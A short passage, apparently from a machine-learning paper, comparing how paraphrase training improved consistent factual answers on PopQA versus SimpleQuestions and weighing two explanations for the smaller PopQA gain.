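| Difficult paraphrases | No separate results | Not tested | No separate results |

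Paraphrase training improved results on PopQA, which is encouraging because PopQA includes many obscure entities. The share of facts answered correctly in every wording rose by 4.5 points, compared with 12.6 on SimpleQuestions. The gain may be smaller because the training helps less with obscure entities, or because the training data came from SimpleQuestions. Separate results for PopQA's popular and obscure subjects, compared at similar starting accuracy, would help to distinguish these explanations.
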